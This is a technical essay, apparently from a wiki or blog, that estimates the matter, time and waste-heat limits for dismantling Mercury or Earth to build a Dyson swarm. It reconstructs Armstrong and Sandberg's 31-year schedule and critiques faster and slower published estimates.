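| Estimate | Areal density (kg/m²) | Distance from the Sun (AU) | Total mass (kg) | Earth masses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson, habitats made from Jupiter | 2,000 | 2 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 320 |
| Wright, shell 1 cm thick | 21 | 1 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Armstrong and Sandberg, half of Mercury | 3.92 | 0.39 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 0.03 |
| Bradbury's assumed density | 1 | 0.39 | 4.2 × 10²² | 0.007 |
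| Armstrong and Sandberg, film alone | 0.008 | 0.39 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.00006 |
| Limit set by sunlight's push | 0.00077 | 1 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.00004 |

### What the Solar System has to offer

The next table lists the matter available from each source. The last column gives the areal density that matter would have if all of it were spread over a full sphere at 1 AU.

| Source | Mass (kg) | Earth masses | Spread over a sphere at 1 AU (kg/m²) |
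|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.0004 | 0.0085 |
| Moon | 7.35 × 10²² | 0.012 | 0.26 |
| Mercury | 3.30 × 10²³ | 0.055 | 1.2 |
| Moons of the giant planets | 5.6 × 10²³ | 0.094 | 2.0 |
| Mars | 6.42 × 10²³ | 0.107 | 2.3 |
| Venus | 4.87 × 10²⁴ | 0.815 | 17 |
| Earth | 5.97 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 21 |
| Giant planets | 2.66 × 10²⁷ | 445 | 9,400 |

Earth has half the combined mass of the inner planets and the Moon, and Venus has most of the rest. Earth has only about 0.2% of the mass of all the planets, because Jupiter alone has 318 times its mass. But most of the mass in the giant planets is hydrogen and helium, so the comparison with the inner planets and the Moon matters more to a builder who needs metal and silicon.

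The asteroid belt has about eleven times the minimum mass for a full sphere at 1 AU, but this margin shrinks if the collectors are farther from the Sun. At Ceres's distance, where the sphere has nearly eight times the area, the belt would provide only 1.1 grams per square metre. At Mercury's distance, it would provide 57 grams per square metre.

### Shadows and collisions

These totals assume that no collector ever shades another. In a real swarm some would, and Wright (2023) gives a formula for collectors on random orbits. With a total area A, the fraction of sunlight they catch is

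1 − exp(−A / 4πr²).

Because some collectors would overlap, a swarm with the same total area as the sphere would catch 63% of the light, and catching 95% would take three times the area. Arranging the orbits carefully could reduce the overlap, but catching nearly all the light could still take up to three times the masses in the first table.

Collisions are a greater danger. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, finds that a collector typically hits another after roughly one orbital period divided by the fraction of the sky the swarm covers. A full swarm on random orbits with no steering would destroy itself within about a year. Each crash produces fragments, which hit other collectors at high speed and produce more.

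The builder could avoid this by choosing orbits that don't cross and by steering the collectors. But the pull of any remaining planets would gradually shift the collectors' orbits, and Lacki estimates that without corrections the orbits could begin to cross within millions of years. A swarm meant to last would therefore need ongoing maintenance.

Maintenance could also use up matter, because sunlight would carry off the finest dust before anyone could recycle it. If a swarm lost a millionth of its mass this way each year, a rate chosen purely for illustration, it would need a thousand times its original mass in replacements over a billion years. The replacements would equal the mass of Mercury for the bare iron film, or 28 Earths for collectors at 3.92 kg per square metre. Over very long periods, the rate of loss could matter more than the mass of the original swarm.

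### A project that wants only sunlight

Leaving aside those very long periods, a builder who wants only power would not need Earth. Suppose the swarm orbits at Mercury's distance from the Sun, its collectors have a mass of 1 kg per square metre and a total area three times that of a sphere at that distance, and half the rock is useless. The swarm would then take about three quarters of Mercury's mass.

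The builder might prefer to work farther out, because a full swarm at Mercury's distance would get hot. If the collectors used all the power on the spot and radiated the heat outward, their outer surfaces would be at about 630 K, compared with 394 K at 1 AU. Under the same assumptions, a swarm at 1 AU would need 1.7 × 10²⁴ kg of material. That is more than the Moon, Mercury and Mars combined, so the builder would have to take part of Venus or make the collectors lighter. At 0.5 kg per square metre, the three smaller bodies would be enough.

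Asteroids alone could supply a full swarm only if the collectors were extremely light. At Mercury's distance, with the same allowances for shading and unusable rock, the whole belt would provide about 10 grams per square metre, hardly more than the bare iron film. A partial swarm is much easier. If half the belt became collectors of 1 kg per square metre at 1 AU, they would catch about 0.4% of the Sun's light. Converting a third of that light into useful power would give nearly 30 billion times the power humanity used in 2019, based on Smith's figure.

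Adding matter to a full swarm would increase its useful output only slightly. Wright (2020) calculates that a full sphere at 1 AU could in principle turn 93% of sunlight into useful work. A larger, cooler sphere could convert more, but halving the 7% loss would take sixteen times the mass.

### A project that wants matter

Habitats with a mass of 1,000 kg per square metre would cover only about 2% of the sphere at 1 AU, even if they used all the matter in Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon. A builder who wanted more living space than that, or thick radiation shielding around most of the swarm, would have to use Earth or the outer planets.

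For computers, the demand for matter has no obvious end either, but each extra kilogram adds less computing speed than the one before. Wright (2023) shows that at the Landauer limit, with a fixed power supply, the number of operations per second is roughly proportional to 1/T, where T is the operating temperature, and T is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the radiator area. If the radiators' mass per unit area stays the same, computing speed therefore grows as the fourth root of their mass, and doubling the mass makes the computers about 19% faster.

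If every inner planet except Earth, along with the Moon, were made into radiators at 1 kg per square metre, they could radiate the Sun's whole output at 184 K. Adding Earth would almost exactly double the radiator area, which would lower the temperature to 154 K and allow 19% more computing. A builder that valued any increase, however small, would have a reason to take Earth apart, though not an urgent one.

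Bradbury's plan was to surround the Sun with several shells of computers, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright finds that at the Landauer limit the inner shells add nothing, because only the temperature of the outermost one matters. Computers that release far more heat than the limit, as today's do, could still benefit from several shells. Five shells, with temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K, could together do work equal to about three and a half times the Sun's output, because each shell reuses the same energy. But at 1 kg per square metre, a radiator at 10 K would have about a third of the Sun's mass, or more than a hundred thousand Earths, so a real design would have to stop at much warmer shells.

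For a builder that needed this much matter, lifting a kilogram from Earth would not take much more energy than lifting it from Venus (63 MJ compared with 54 MJ). Ganymede, the largest of the giant planets' moons, takes about as much as Earth, because nearly all the energy goes into escaping from Jupiter. The giant planets take much more, starting at about 230 MJ per kilogram for Uranus, and much of their heavier material lies deep inside.

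## How fast could Mercury be dismantled?

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that automated machines, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels, could take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days. Other published figures range from 11 days to 174 years, though nobody disputes Mercury's binding energy. The 11-day figure is based on the assumption that industry can double in size within hours, and the 174-year figure is too high by a factor of about a million.

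### The 31-year schedule

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan is a feedback loop. Solar panels power mines and launchers on Mercury, and factories turn the launched rock into solar collectors. The collectors beam power to Mercury to run more mines and launchers.

The first power source is a 1 km² array on Mercury's surface. Turning a load of rock into collectors and moving them into their orbits is assumed to take five years. As before, collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch, a tenth of that energy goes to lifting, and half of the planet becomes collectors. The one-third figure now includes the losses in beaming power to Mercury.

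On these assumptions, power rises in five-year steps at first, and the steps then merge into smooth exponential growth. Most of Mercury's mass leaves in the last four years. Armstrong and Sandberg think the details matter little, because if the loop works at all, a few rounds of mining and building will dismantle the planet.

The 31-year schedule comes from a March 2013 preprint. The version published in *Acta Astronautica* reportedly cuts the eight-page section containing the schedule to one paragraph, so the commonly cited figure may not have been peer reviewed. According to the preprint, an unpublished analysis by Bradbury inspired the calculation. Bradbury's related 1999 draft, *Matrioshka Brains*, warns readers that it has not been peer reviewed either. Armstrong gave a longer estimate of roughly fifty years in a 2012 lecture, according to the Space.com article *How to Build a Dyson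 Swarm*.

### Rebuilding the calculation

The preprint gives no equations for the schedule, but its assumptions are enough to reconstruct it. A square kilometre of collector at Mercury's distance delivers 3.03 gigawatts. At 9 MJ/kg, a tenth of that power lifts 34 kg of rock a second, or about a million tonnes a year. Half the rock lifted over five years is enough for about 680 km² of new collectors at 3.92 kg per square metre.

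Each square kilometre therefore pays for about 135 km² of new collector a year, but the new collectors start work only five years after their rock leaves the ground. If A(t) is the working area after t years, then

dA/dt = r × A(t − 5), with r = 135 per year.

Steady exponential growth at a rate g fits this equation if

g = r × e^(−5g).

The solution is g = 0.985 per year, so the swarm doubles about every eight and a half months. Without the five-year delay, it would double in less than two days.

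Starting with 1 km² and nothing on the way gives the following schedule.

| Year | Working collectors (km²) | Power delivered (W) | Share of Mercury lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 × 10⁹ | 0 |
| 10 | 680 | 2 × 10¹² | almost 0 |
| 20 | 53 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00002% |
| 30 | 1.3 trillion | 4 × 10²¹ | 0.4% |
| 35 | 170 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 52% |
| 35.6 | 320 trillion | 10²⁴ | 100% |

This rebuilt schedule takes about four and a half years longer than Armstrong and Sandberg's. Allowing for the planet's gravity to weaken as it shrinks saves half a year. It isn't clear where the other four years come from, but modest changes to the assumptions can have effects of this size. For example, halving the mass of each collector brings the total down to 32 years. In both schedules, 98% of the planet leaves in the last four years.

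When the last rock leaves Mercury, the working collectors catch less than 1% of the Sun's light. More than 99% of the planet's material is still in factories or on its way to its final orbit, and the swarm takes another five years to complete.

Starting with an array ten times larger would shorten the project by only 2.3 years, because the array would grow tenfold in that time anyway. Panels fixed to the ground at Mercury's equator would spend half their time in darkness and much of the rest at a poor angle to the Sun, but this would add only about a year. Lowering the collectors' efficiency from a third to a tenth would add ten years. If a tenth of the working collectors failed every year, that would add less than a year.

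thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post that examines the plan, suggests one way to speed up the start. Panels covering Mercury's surface could catch a great deal of sunlight before anyone launched anything. The post puts this sunlight at 6.5 × 10¹⁵ W, but its own figures for the planet's size and the strength of sunlight give 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W. In the rebuilt schedule, the swarm takes more than 18 years to catch that much. Building on the ground first could therefore shorten about half of the schedule, if ground panels took less than five years to make and install.

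### The same plan on Earth

The same equation works for Earth, with stronger gravity and weaker sunlight. Suppose the first square kilometre of collector is already in space, all later collectors stay at 1 AU, and the atmosphere has no effect. As before, half of the planet's material becomes collectors at 3.92 kg per square metre.

The result depends on how much energy goes into processing and losses. If lifting still accounts for only a tenth of the total, each kilogram from Earth takes about 625 MJ, and the growth rate is 0.40 per year. That is probably too pessimistic, because refining a kilogram of rock shouldn't take seven times as much energy on Earth as on Mercury. If processing and losses stay at Mercury's 81 MJ/kg, each kilogram takes about 144 MJ, and the growth rate is 0.61 per year.

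Growth on Earth is only 1.6 to 2.5 times slower than on Mercury, even though taking Earth apart needs about 140 times as much energy. Some of the slowdown comes from Earth's weaker sunlight rather than its gravity. If Earth had Mercury's sunlight and processing still took 81 MJ/kg, the growth rate would be 0.91 per year, slightly below Mercury's. If a tenth of the energy goes to lifting, gravity and weaker sunlight contribute about equally to the slowdown.

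Dismantling all of Earth would take about 65 years at the faster rate and 100 at the slower one, compared with 36 for Mercury. Earth has 18 times as much mass, but at these growth rates the industry would become 18 times larger in only about five to seven more years.

The energy needed per kilogram has little effect on how fast Mercury could be dismantled, because the five-year delay slows growth so much. During one delay, each collector supplies enough energy to make hundreds more. If each kilogram took ten times as much energy, each collector would still supply enough to make dozens, and the swarm would need only a few more rounds of building to make up the difference. Energy would matter more if the delay were much shorter.

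| Time to make and place a collector | Mercury (years) | Earth, 81 MJ/kg for processing (years) | Earth, a tenth of energy for lifting (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.7 | 6 | 17 |
| 1 year | 10 | 21 | 40 |
| 5 years | 36 | 65 | 101 |
| 10 years | 63 | 110 | 162 |
| 20 years | 112 | 188 | 266 |

With a twenty-year delay, Earth takes 1.7 to 2.4 times as long to dismantle as Mercury, and with a one-month delay it takes 3.4 to 10 times as long. With no delay, the growth rate on Mercury would be 11 to 46 times that on Earth. A builder with very fast machines would therefore have more reason to start with Mercury than one with slow machines, though it would also finish Earth sooner.

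These times leave out waste heat, which would slow both projects long before the end.

### Eleven days for Mercury, twelve years for almost everything

The fastest published estimate comes from a mailing-list discussion. Leitl (1999), in *SPACE*, quotes Bradbury as saying that dismantling Mercury and capturing the Sun's entire output would take about 11 days, using collectors with a mass of 1 kg per square metre. Bradbury added that, with the Sun's full output available, taking apart everything except Jupiter and Saturn would take about 12 years. Saturn would then take about 60 years and Jupiter about 600.

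Leitl found 11 days "awfully swift" and asked how anyone would do it. In *SPACE*, Bradbury (1999) replied that it would need nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule and can double their own mass very quickly. He pictured mass drivers all over the planet launching selected material into space, while a growing array of collectors beamed power down to them.

Removing the delay from the growth model gives a similar answer. Suppose collectors have a mass of 1 kg per square metre, all of Mercury's rock is usable, and new collectors start work as soon as there is energy to make and launch them. With the other assumptions unchanged, a 1 km² array would grow into a full swarm in 13 days, and the rest of Mercury would be gone two or three days later. Bradbury's 11 days is therefore in the right range for a project limited only by energy. But the whole industry, including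 mines, refineries and launchers, would have to double in size about every six hours.

The collectors also need time to spread out. Half an orbit at Mercury's distance takes 44 days, so a collector launched at an ordinary speed couldn't reach the far side of the Sun in 11 days. If collectors moved away from Mercury at 5 km/s after escaping its gravity, they would be less than 5 million km away after 11 days. A swarm filling the space within that distance could catch only about 0.2% of the Sun's light. Even with no losses, gathering Mercury's binding energy at that rate would take about a month.

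Bradbury said that two things limited how fast the work could go, the time needed to move collectors to the far side of the Sun and how thin the collectors could be. In a later message, he said that these had the greatest effect in his computer simulations. But 11 days looks too short for either half of the claim unless the collectors travelled far faster than they needed to escape Mercury.

The 12-year figure is counted from the swarm's completion, so it depends on energy and not on growth. By the uniform-ball formula, the Sun's whole output over about 2.4 years would equal the combined binding energy of everything except Jupiter and Saturn. Saturn would take another 18 years and Jupiter about 170. Bradbury's estimates are three to five times these minimums, which is reasonable because they also include enough energy to break every atomic bond in a planet.

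Uranus and Neptune take up nearly all of the 12 years because they account for 98% of the binding energy. Dismantling Earth, Venus and Mars together would take at least 12 days of the Sun's output. A full swarm would take a little over two months to supply the energy for Earth alone, assuming its collectors are one-third efficient and processing takes 81 MJ/kg. Once a builder had the Sun's whole output, Earth's extra binding energy would add weeks to the project.

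### Where 174 years comes from

In 2012, the futurist George Dvorsky publicised Armstrong's plan, and the Forbes writer Alex Knapp attacked it with help from the astronomer Phil Plait. According to Vice's *Forget Wimpy Plans and NIMBYs, Let’s Solve the Energy Crisis*, Knapp found that the first collectors would need 120 trillion years to produce the energy for dismantling Mercury, and that even a swarm around the whole Sun would need 174 years.

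The second result can't be right. Plait put the energy at 2 × 10³⁰ J, which the Sun emits in about an hour and a half. Spreading that energy over 174 years gives an average power of 3.6 × 10²⁰ W, about a millionth of the Sun's output, so Knapp probably misplaced a factor of a million.

Other writers then gave the 174-year figure different meanings. Boyle's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* presented it as the time needed to recover the energy spent on destroying Mercury. IFLScience's *Humanity Could Make Our Own Dyson Swarm* later gave it as the time the dismantling itself could take if the builders went slowly. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions about losses and processing, a complete swarm would need less than three days to recover all the energy spent on dismantling Mercury.

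The arithmetic behind the 120 trillion years is more reasonable. One square kilometre of Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would need about 20 trillion years to gather the same energy, and a smaller or less efficient array would need longer. But this assumes that the first collectors are never used to make more. World of Weird Things' *why we won’t build a dyson sphere soon* criticises Knapp for ignoring this feedback, even after someone had pointed it out to him.

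World of Weird Things rejects the plan for other reasons, including the cost, the need for people to repair the machines, and the energy lost in beaming power home. That energy loss mainly concerns power sent to Earth, whereas the growth loop only has to send power to Mercury. A green laser beam from a mirror one metre wide would spread to about 150 km after crossing Mercury's orbit, which is much narrower than the planet's 4,880 km diameter, though aiming so many beams would be difficult. Bradbury estimated that receivers tuned to the laser's colour could turn 70% to 90% of the light into electricity.

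### How quickly can factories copy themselves?

The growth model counts only collectors and assumes there are always enough mines, refineries and launchers to use all their power. The first square kilometre of collector, with a mass of about 3,900 tonnes, provides enough power to lift a million tonnes of rock a year. Someone would have to deliver the machinery to mine, refine and launch that much material, or send a smaller factory that could build it.

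The plan still works when the calculation includes the machinery's mass. If nine tenths of the usable material went into machinery and only a tenth into collectors, dismantling Mercury would take about 55 years. The time needed to build the machinery is a bigger problem. If a factory takes ten years to make another factory of the same size, extra power won't shorten that time.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can eventually do any task people can, including building more machines. They think a major government could plausibly set up a small mine on Mercury today, with a factory in orbit making collectors from the rock. They describe their plan as a fully automated version of this. They also cite a 1980 NASA design for a self-replicating lunar factory and expect future engineers to do better.

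But the same preprint also describes a much slower machine, a 500-ton, fusion-powered space probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980. It would take 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it gathered fuel so slowly. Such probes would need 59 doublings, or about 30,000 years, to equal Mercury's mass. A solar-powered factory on Mercury wouldn't be delayed by gathering fuel, so 500 years is a poor estimate for this project, but it does show how much the schedule depends on the factory's design.

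If copying time is the only limit, Earth would take only slightly longer to dismantle than Mercury. Matching Earth's mass would take about four more doublings than matching Mercury's. With a copying time of one year, Earth would take 63 years and Mercury 59.

Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel that explains science, uses this kind of calculation. It counts about 60 doublings from a square kilometre to a full swarm and says that if collectors took a month to build, the swarm could be finished within a decade. Sixty monthly doublings would take five years, so the estimate leaves some room for delay. The growth model gives a shorter time, 1.7 years for a one-month delay, because each collector powers the construction of many others, not just one.

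In *Self-replicating factories*, Bradbury (1999) also made a slower estimate without nanotechnology, suggesting that people could build a Dyson shell of microprocessors within 300 years if silicon wafer production kept growing at its current rate. Another member of the mailing list replied that the growth in the use of horses in the nineteenth century would produce a shell of horse dung just as quickly. Wafer production grew in an economy with customers, suppliers and workers, so its past growth is weak evidence about machines working alone on Mercury.

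More recent work has concentrated on the Moon. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls it an ideal base for manufacturing and argues that simple nuclear reactors could be made from lunar materials. Ellery regards self-replication as a near-term technology, but thinks that AI based on language models is poorly suited to the physical world because it lacks experience of sensing and moving. If that is right, better language models alone won't produce the automated factories the plan needs. Showing that such factories are possible also wouldn't establish whether they would take a month or a decade to copy themselves.

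The factories would have to make practically everything they use. If just one millionth of the collectors' mass had to come from Earth, perhaps as control chips, the deliveries would total 165 trillion tonnes, and the vacuum-tube launcher Shubov describes would need about a billion years to send them. Bradbury thought nanotechnology would make self-sufficiency easier. When he asked Freitas why tiny factories might be better than large ones, Freitas said they need fewer kinds of parts. Bradbury estimated that they would need 10 to 15 chemical elements, though he admitted that Mercury might be short of one of them.

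### Digging two kilometres a day

The end of the schedule would also require very fast digging. When half of Mercury is gone, the launchers in the rebuilt schedule would have to remove about 120 kg from every square metre of the remaining surface every second, which would lower the ground by about 2 km a day. For the whole planet to disappear in 11 days, the ground would have to sink by an average of 2.6 metres a second.

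A 30 km launch track serving a strip of ground ten metres wide would have to launch 37,000 tonnes a second to keep up. That is equivalent to a continuous beam of solid iron more than a metre thick leaving the track. The machines would also have to keep the tracks straight and supplied with rock while the ground beneath them sank.

Energy alone can't solve this problem. Leitl made a similar point in 1999. He thought the hard part would be spreading out a planet's material without making it unusable, and he wanted to see an easy way to turn power into such coordinated activity. Bradbury answered that the easiest way would be to vaporise the planet and let the vapour condense, though he suspected this would waste energy. He preferred to dismantle the planet piece by piece and launch only what the builders needed.

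Vaporising the planet would remove the need for the launch tracks but would require machinery to catch the vapour. Bradbury used an average flow of about 10¹⁷ kg per second, which a collecting sphere 100,000 km in radius could catch at about one kilogram per square metre per second. But Mercury's mass divided by 11 days is about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ kg per second, so the sphere would need nearly twice that radius to keep the same rate per square metre.

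The launched material would also have to be spread out. In the five-year schedule, nearly all of Mercury is in factories or in transit at the end. If too much of it stayed close together, its own gravity would pull it back into a planet. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that finding good orbits would become more complicated as the swarm filled up, but they keep the five-year delay constant.

A limit on digging speed would change the schedule far more than a small change in energy use. Suppose, for illustration, that the machines could lower the ground by at most 10 metres a day. Mercury's industry would reach that speed after about 30 years, with almost all of the planet left, and would take another 670 years to reach the centre. Digging to Earth's centre at the same speed would take about 1,700 years, only 2.6 times as long, because the time depends on the planet's radius and not on its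 binding energy.

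## Does waste heat set the limit, rather than energy?

Machines on a planet's surface have to survive the power sent to them. Leitl raised this objection in July 1999 against Bradbury's claim that dismantling Mercury would take 11 days. He doubted that delicate machinery could withstand even ten times Mercury's already intense sunlight, which would be about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ W. Bradbury's 11 days would need an average of 1.9 × 10²⁴ W, about a million times as much.

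Bradbury had named the thickness of the collectors and their travel time as the main limits on speed, but Leitl thought the bottleneck was "obviously elsewhere". He was willing to assume nanotechnology, but machines that copy themselves faster don't help the ground get rid of heat. The next day Bradbury admitted that he had glossed over the problem, and he suggested several ways around it. Some of them work, at least in principle, but a builder who put launchers of ordinary efficiency on Mercury would reach the heat limit long before running short of energy.

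### How fast a surface can shed heat

Space has no air to carry heat away, so a hot surface cools by radiating. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate as σT⁴ watts per square metre, the same formula used for the swarm's radiators. Very little heat comes back from the dark sky. *Keeping It Cool Mining Bitcoin in Space*, an article about running computers in orbit, uses Pluto's temperature to estimate that the sky contributes at most 0.067 watts per square metre.

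Suppose that each joule of lifting energy comes with w joules of waste heat. Taking apart a body with binding energy U then produces wU joules of heat. If the surface stays at temperature T and keeps its original area, the heat-limited time is

t = wU / (4πR²σT⁴).

A launcher that turns half its electricity into motion has w = 1, the value thequantummilkman also assumes. At 1,000 K, each square metre of surface radiates 56.7 kilowatts, and Mercury's whole surface radiates 4.2 × 10¹⁸ W. At that rate, taking Mercury apart takes about 13,000 years. The table gives the times for w = 1, counting only the heat from launching.

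| Body | 300 K | 1,000 K | 2,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 34 million years | 270,000 years | 17,000 years |
| Mercury | 1.7 million years | 13,000 years | 840 years |
| Moon | 230,000 years | 1,800 years | 115 years |
| Ceres | 1,900 years | 15 years | 11 months |
| Asteroid 50 km in radius | 3 years | 9 days | 13 hours |

Most electronics would work at 300 K, but very few would at 1,000 K. At around 2,000 K, the ground melts. The post by thequantummilkman gives about 4,000 K as the melting point of tantalum hafnium carbide, the most heat-resistant material it considers. If the builder could make the entire launch system from this material and run it at its melting point, dismantling Mercury would still take about 50 years.

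The table also leaves out sunlight. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, sunlight alone heats a black surface to an average of about 450 K, so the 300 K column would require shading the planet. At 1,000 K, absorbed sunlight accounts for only about 4% of the heat the surface can radiate.

### Why small bodies cool faster

For a uniform ball, U = (16/15)π²Gρ²R⁵. Putting this into the formula gives

t = 4πwGρ²R³ / (15σT⁴).

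The time therefore grows as the square of the density and the cube of the radius. Binding energy grows as the fifth power of the radius, but the surface that sheds the heat grows only as the square. The asteroid in the table has about a fiftieth of Mercury's radius, which shortens the time by a factor of more than 100,000. Its lower density, 2.5 g/cm³, shortens the time by nearly another factor of five.

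In practice, the surface shrinks as the work goes on, which makes every time in the table five thirds as long unless the builder adds radiators. Mercury at 1,000 K then takes about 22,000 years. The lift energy at the surface of a uniform ball is (4/3)πGρr² per kilogram, and the area is 4πr². Both shrink at the same rate, so the mass that can leave each second stays constant:

rate = 3σT⁴ / (wGρ).

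The radius cancels out, so two bodies of the same density can lose mass at the same rate at the same temperature, whatever their size. At 1,000 K the rate is about 470 million tonnes a second for Mercury and almost the same for Earth. Earth's stronger gravity means seven times as much heat per kilogram removed, which its surface can radiate because it is seven times as large. A builder who wants a fixed tonnage and leaves the processing for later would get it about equally fast from either planet. To go faster at the same temperature and efficiency, the builder would have to work on more bodies at once.

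Processing the rock before launch would be far slower. At 81 MJ/kg, the figure used for the payback times, processing all of Mercury on its surface would take about 200,000 years with the surface radiating heat at 1,000 K. The small asteroid would lose most of its advantage, because processing it on its surface at 300 K would take more than 230,000 years, compared with three years for launch alone.

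In space, the same heat is easy to shed because the material can be spread over a much larger area. A sheet of 3.92 kg per square metre, kept edge-on to the Sun and radiating from both sides at 300 K, would lose 81 MJ/kg in four days. The builder should therefore launch raw rock and refine it afterwards, even though that means lifting useless material too.

### When the 31-year schedule overheats

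Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule sets no limit on heat. In the rebuilt version, the power sent to Mercury would heat the surface to 1,000 K in about year 23 if all the processing happened there, or in about year 26 if only the launching did. In either case, more than 99.99% of the planet would still be in place. By the end, with 10²⁴ W arriving, the surface would have to reach about 22,000 K to radiate that much power.

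The analysis by thequantummilkman reaches a similar result. The heat limit arrives about two decades into the project and adds decades to millennia, depending on what temperature the machines can withstand. Exponential growth could still make the industry enormous in a few decades, but after that most of the new power would have to go somewhere other than Mercury.

### Wasting less energy

A more efficient launcher produces less heat for the same amount of lifting. If a fraction η of the power arriving at the surface becomes lifting energy, the waste heat per unit of lifting energy is w = (1 − η)/η. At 1,000 K, this gives the following times.

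| Share of power that becomes lifting energy | Mercury (years) | Earth (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13,000 | 270,000 |
| 90% | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| 99% | 140 | 2,800 |
| 99.9% | 13 | 270 |

Removing nearly all of Mercury in four years, as the 31-year schedule does at its end, would require losing no more than about 0.03% of the energy as heat. Doing it in 11 days would require keeping losses below about two parts in a million. Digging alone would exceed that limit, because at one kilojoule per kilogram, roughly what Thangavelautham's model uses for loose material, the heat from digging would take two and a half years to radiate away.

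The percentages cover every loss on the surface, including those in receiving the power. Receivers tuned to a single laser wavelength would waste less than ordinary solar cells, which have to convert the many wavelengths in sunlight. But even if the receivers were 90% efficient, the top of Bradbury's estimate, and the launcher were perfect, dismantling Mercury would take 1,500 years.

The 1,500-year estimate still assumes receivers that work at 1,000 K. Solar cells become less efficient as they get hotter, so thequantummilkman expects the receivers to be the weakest part of the system. If they could run no hotter than 400 K and had to shed their own heat from the planet's surface, the estimate would rise to nearly 60,000 years.

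Bradbury also suggested using the incoming beam to heat boilers to between 1,500 and 3,000 °C, which could drive turbines. A boiler at 3,000 °C with radiators at 1,000 K could turn at most 69% of the heat into work. Tuned light is the better choice, but it can't solve the waste heat problem by itself.

### Sending the heat away with the rock

Bradbury expected the planet to absorb the first of the waste heat. By thequantummilkman's figures, it takes about 500 joules to warm a kilogram of rock by one degree, so the Sun's whole output would heat Mercury by more than a degree a second if it spread evenly. The post says the planet would melt in a few hours, but at that rate it would take less than half an hour.

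Heat doesn't spread evenly through rock, though. At the post's diffusion rate for silicates, it would penetrate only about 25 metres in ten years. A builder could pump hot fluid deeper, but the planet could still hold only a limited amount, and any heat stored in rock would come out again when the machines dug up that rock.

The departing rock is more useful for removing heat. Leitl had already considered launching hot cargo, but he questioned how much heat it could carry and pointed out that the launch coils would get hot too. Bradbury responded by proposing to launch molten rock in heat-resistant containers, or to freeze only the outside of each load and let the rest cool in space.

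Warming rock from 450 K to 1,000 K takes about 0.28 MJ/kg, or 3% of the energy needed to lift it off Mercury. The launched rock could therefore carry away all the waste heat without melting if at least 97% of the power went into lifting it. Rock melted at about 2,000 K could carry roughly 1.2 MJ/kg, which would lower the required efficiency to 88%. Launching faster would produce more heat but also more rock to carry it, so waste heat would not set a minimum time for taking Mercury apart this way. On Earth, even molten rock would be enough only if the efficiency were about 98%.

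Getting the heat into the cargo is difficult because heat flows on its own only from hotter things to cooler ones. The coils and receivers would have to run hotter than the rock they were heating or use refrigerators. A perfect refrigerator moving heat from 400 K to 1,000 K uses 1.5 joules of work for every joule it moves, and that work also becomes heat. With such refrigerators, solid cargo could carry away the waste heat only if the system were almost 99% efficient. Much of the planet's deep material is already hot, so it could absorb less. Even so, hot cargo is one of the better answers to Leitl's objection, because it requires very good machines rather than nearly perfect ones.

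Another of thequantummilkman's ideas would leave most of the heat in orbit. Machines on the ground would throw rock only a few hundred metres up, using about a kilojoule per kilogram, and a large metal scoop in a fast orbit would catch it. The collision would put up to 9 MJ of heat into the scoop for every kilogram it caught. A scoop thirty times heavier than its load would warm by about 560 °C if the heat spread evenly, and it could cool in space. But the scoop would hit the rock at over 4 km/s, several times the speed of a rifle bullet, and thequantummilkman leaves open how large it would have to be to survive.

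### Radiators on towers

Leitl and Bradbury both discussed "beanstalks", very tall towers made of a diamond-like material. Leitl wanted to launch from the tops, where the machinery would face mostly cold space. Bradbury added radiators to the tops and proposed growing the towers from the bottom, so that their surface area could grow with the amount of heat. A shell of radiators at ten times Mercury's radius would have a hundred times the planet's surface area. At 1,000 K and 50% efficiency, the heat-limited time would fall from 13,000 years to about 130. Adding more panels at the same height wouldn't help much, because they would mostly radiate at one another.

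The radiators would need little material, but pumping the heat up to them would be harder. If each kilogram of coolant carried one megajoule, the pumps would have to lift more than five kilograms of coolant for every kilogram of rock launched. The descending coolant could return most of the energy used to raise it, but if the cycle lost just 10%, the loss would be over 4 MJ per kilogram of rock, almost as much as the heat being removed.

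The towers would also be hard to hold up, though Leitl thought Mercury was probably small enough for them. An ordinary space elevator hangs from an orbit in which a satellite stays above the same point on the ground. Because Mercury turns only once every 59 days, that orbit would be about 243,000 km from the planet's centre, beyond the roughly 220,000 km within which its gravity dominates the Sun's. The towers would therefore have to stand on the ground or rest on moving supports. The blog post suggests orbital rings, which are bands of material that circle a planet and hold up platforms by magnetic force. Towers could help a slower project, but hot cargo would remove heat with much less extra machinery.

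### Can sunlight heat Mercury more than the Sun's surface?

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs 10²⁴ W delivered to Mercury, which a critic in an online argument claimed was impossible. Mirrors can't make sunlight brighter than the surface it came from, and the critic estimated that they could focus at most about 10¹⁵ W on the planet.

Mirrors and lenses cannot use sunlight to heat Mercury above 5,772 K, the temperature of the Sun's surface. At best, they could fill the whole sky, as seen from every point on Mercury, with images of the Sun. Each square metre of ground would then receive 63 megawatts, as much as a square metre of the Sun's surface emits, and would warm to 5,772 K, where it would radiate as much as it received. If mirrors could make the ground hotter than that, an engine running between Mercury and the Sun could produce work from nothing.

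However, the critic's limit of 10¹⁵ W is far too low. The limit is the Sun's output divided by the square of the ratio of the Sun's radius to Mercury's. The critic gave that ratio as half a million, but it is only about 285, so the correct limit is 4.7 × 10²¹ W, several million times the critic's figure. Even without mirrors, Mercury already receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W, which is more than the critic's limit.

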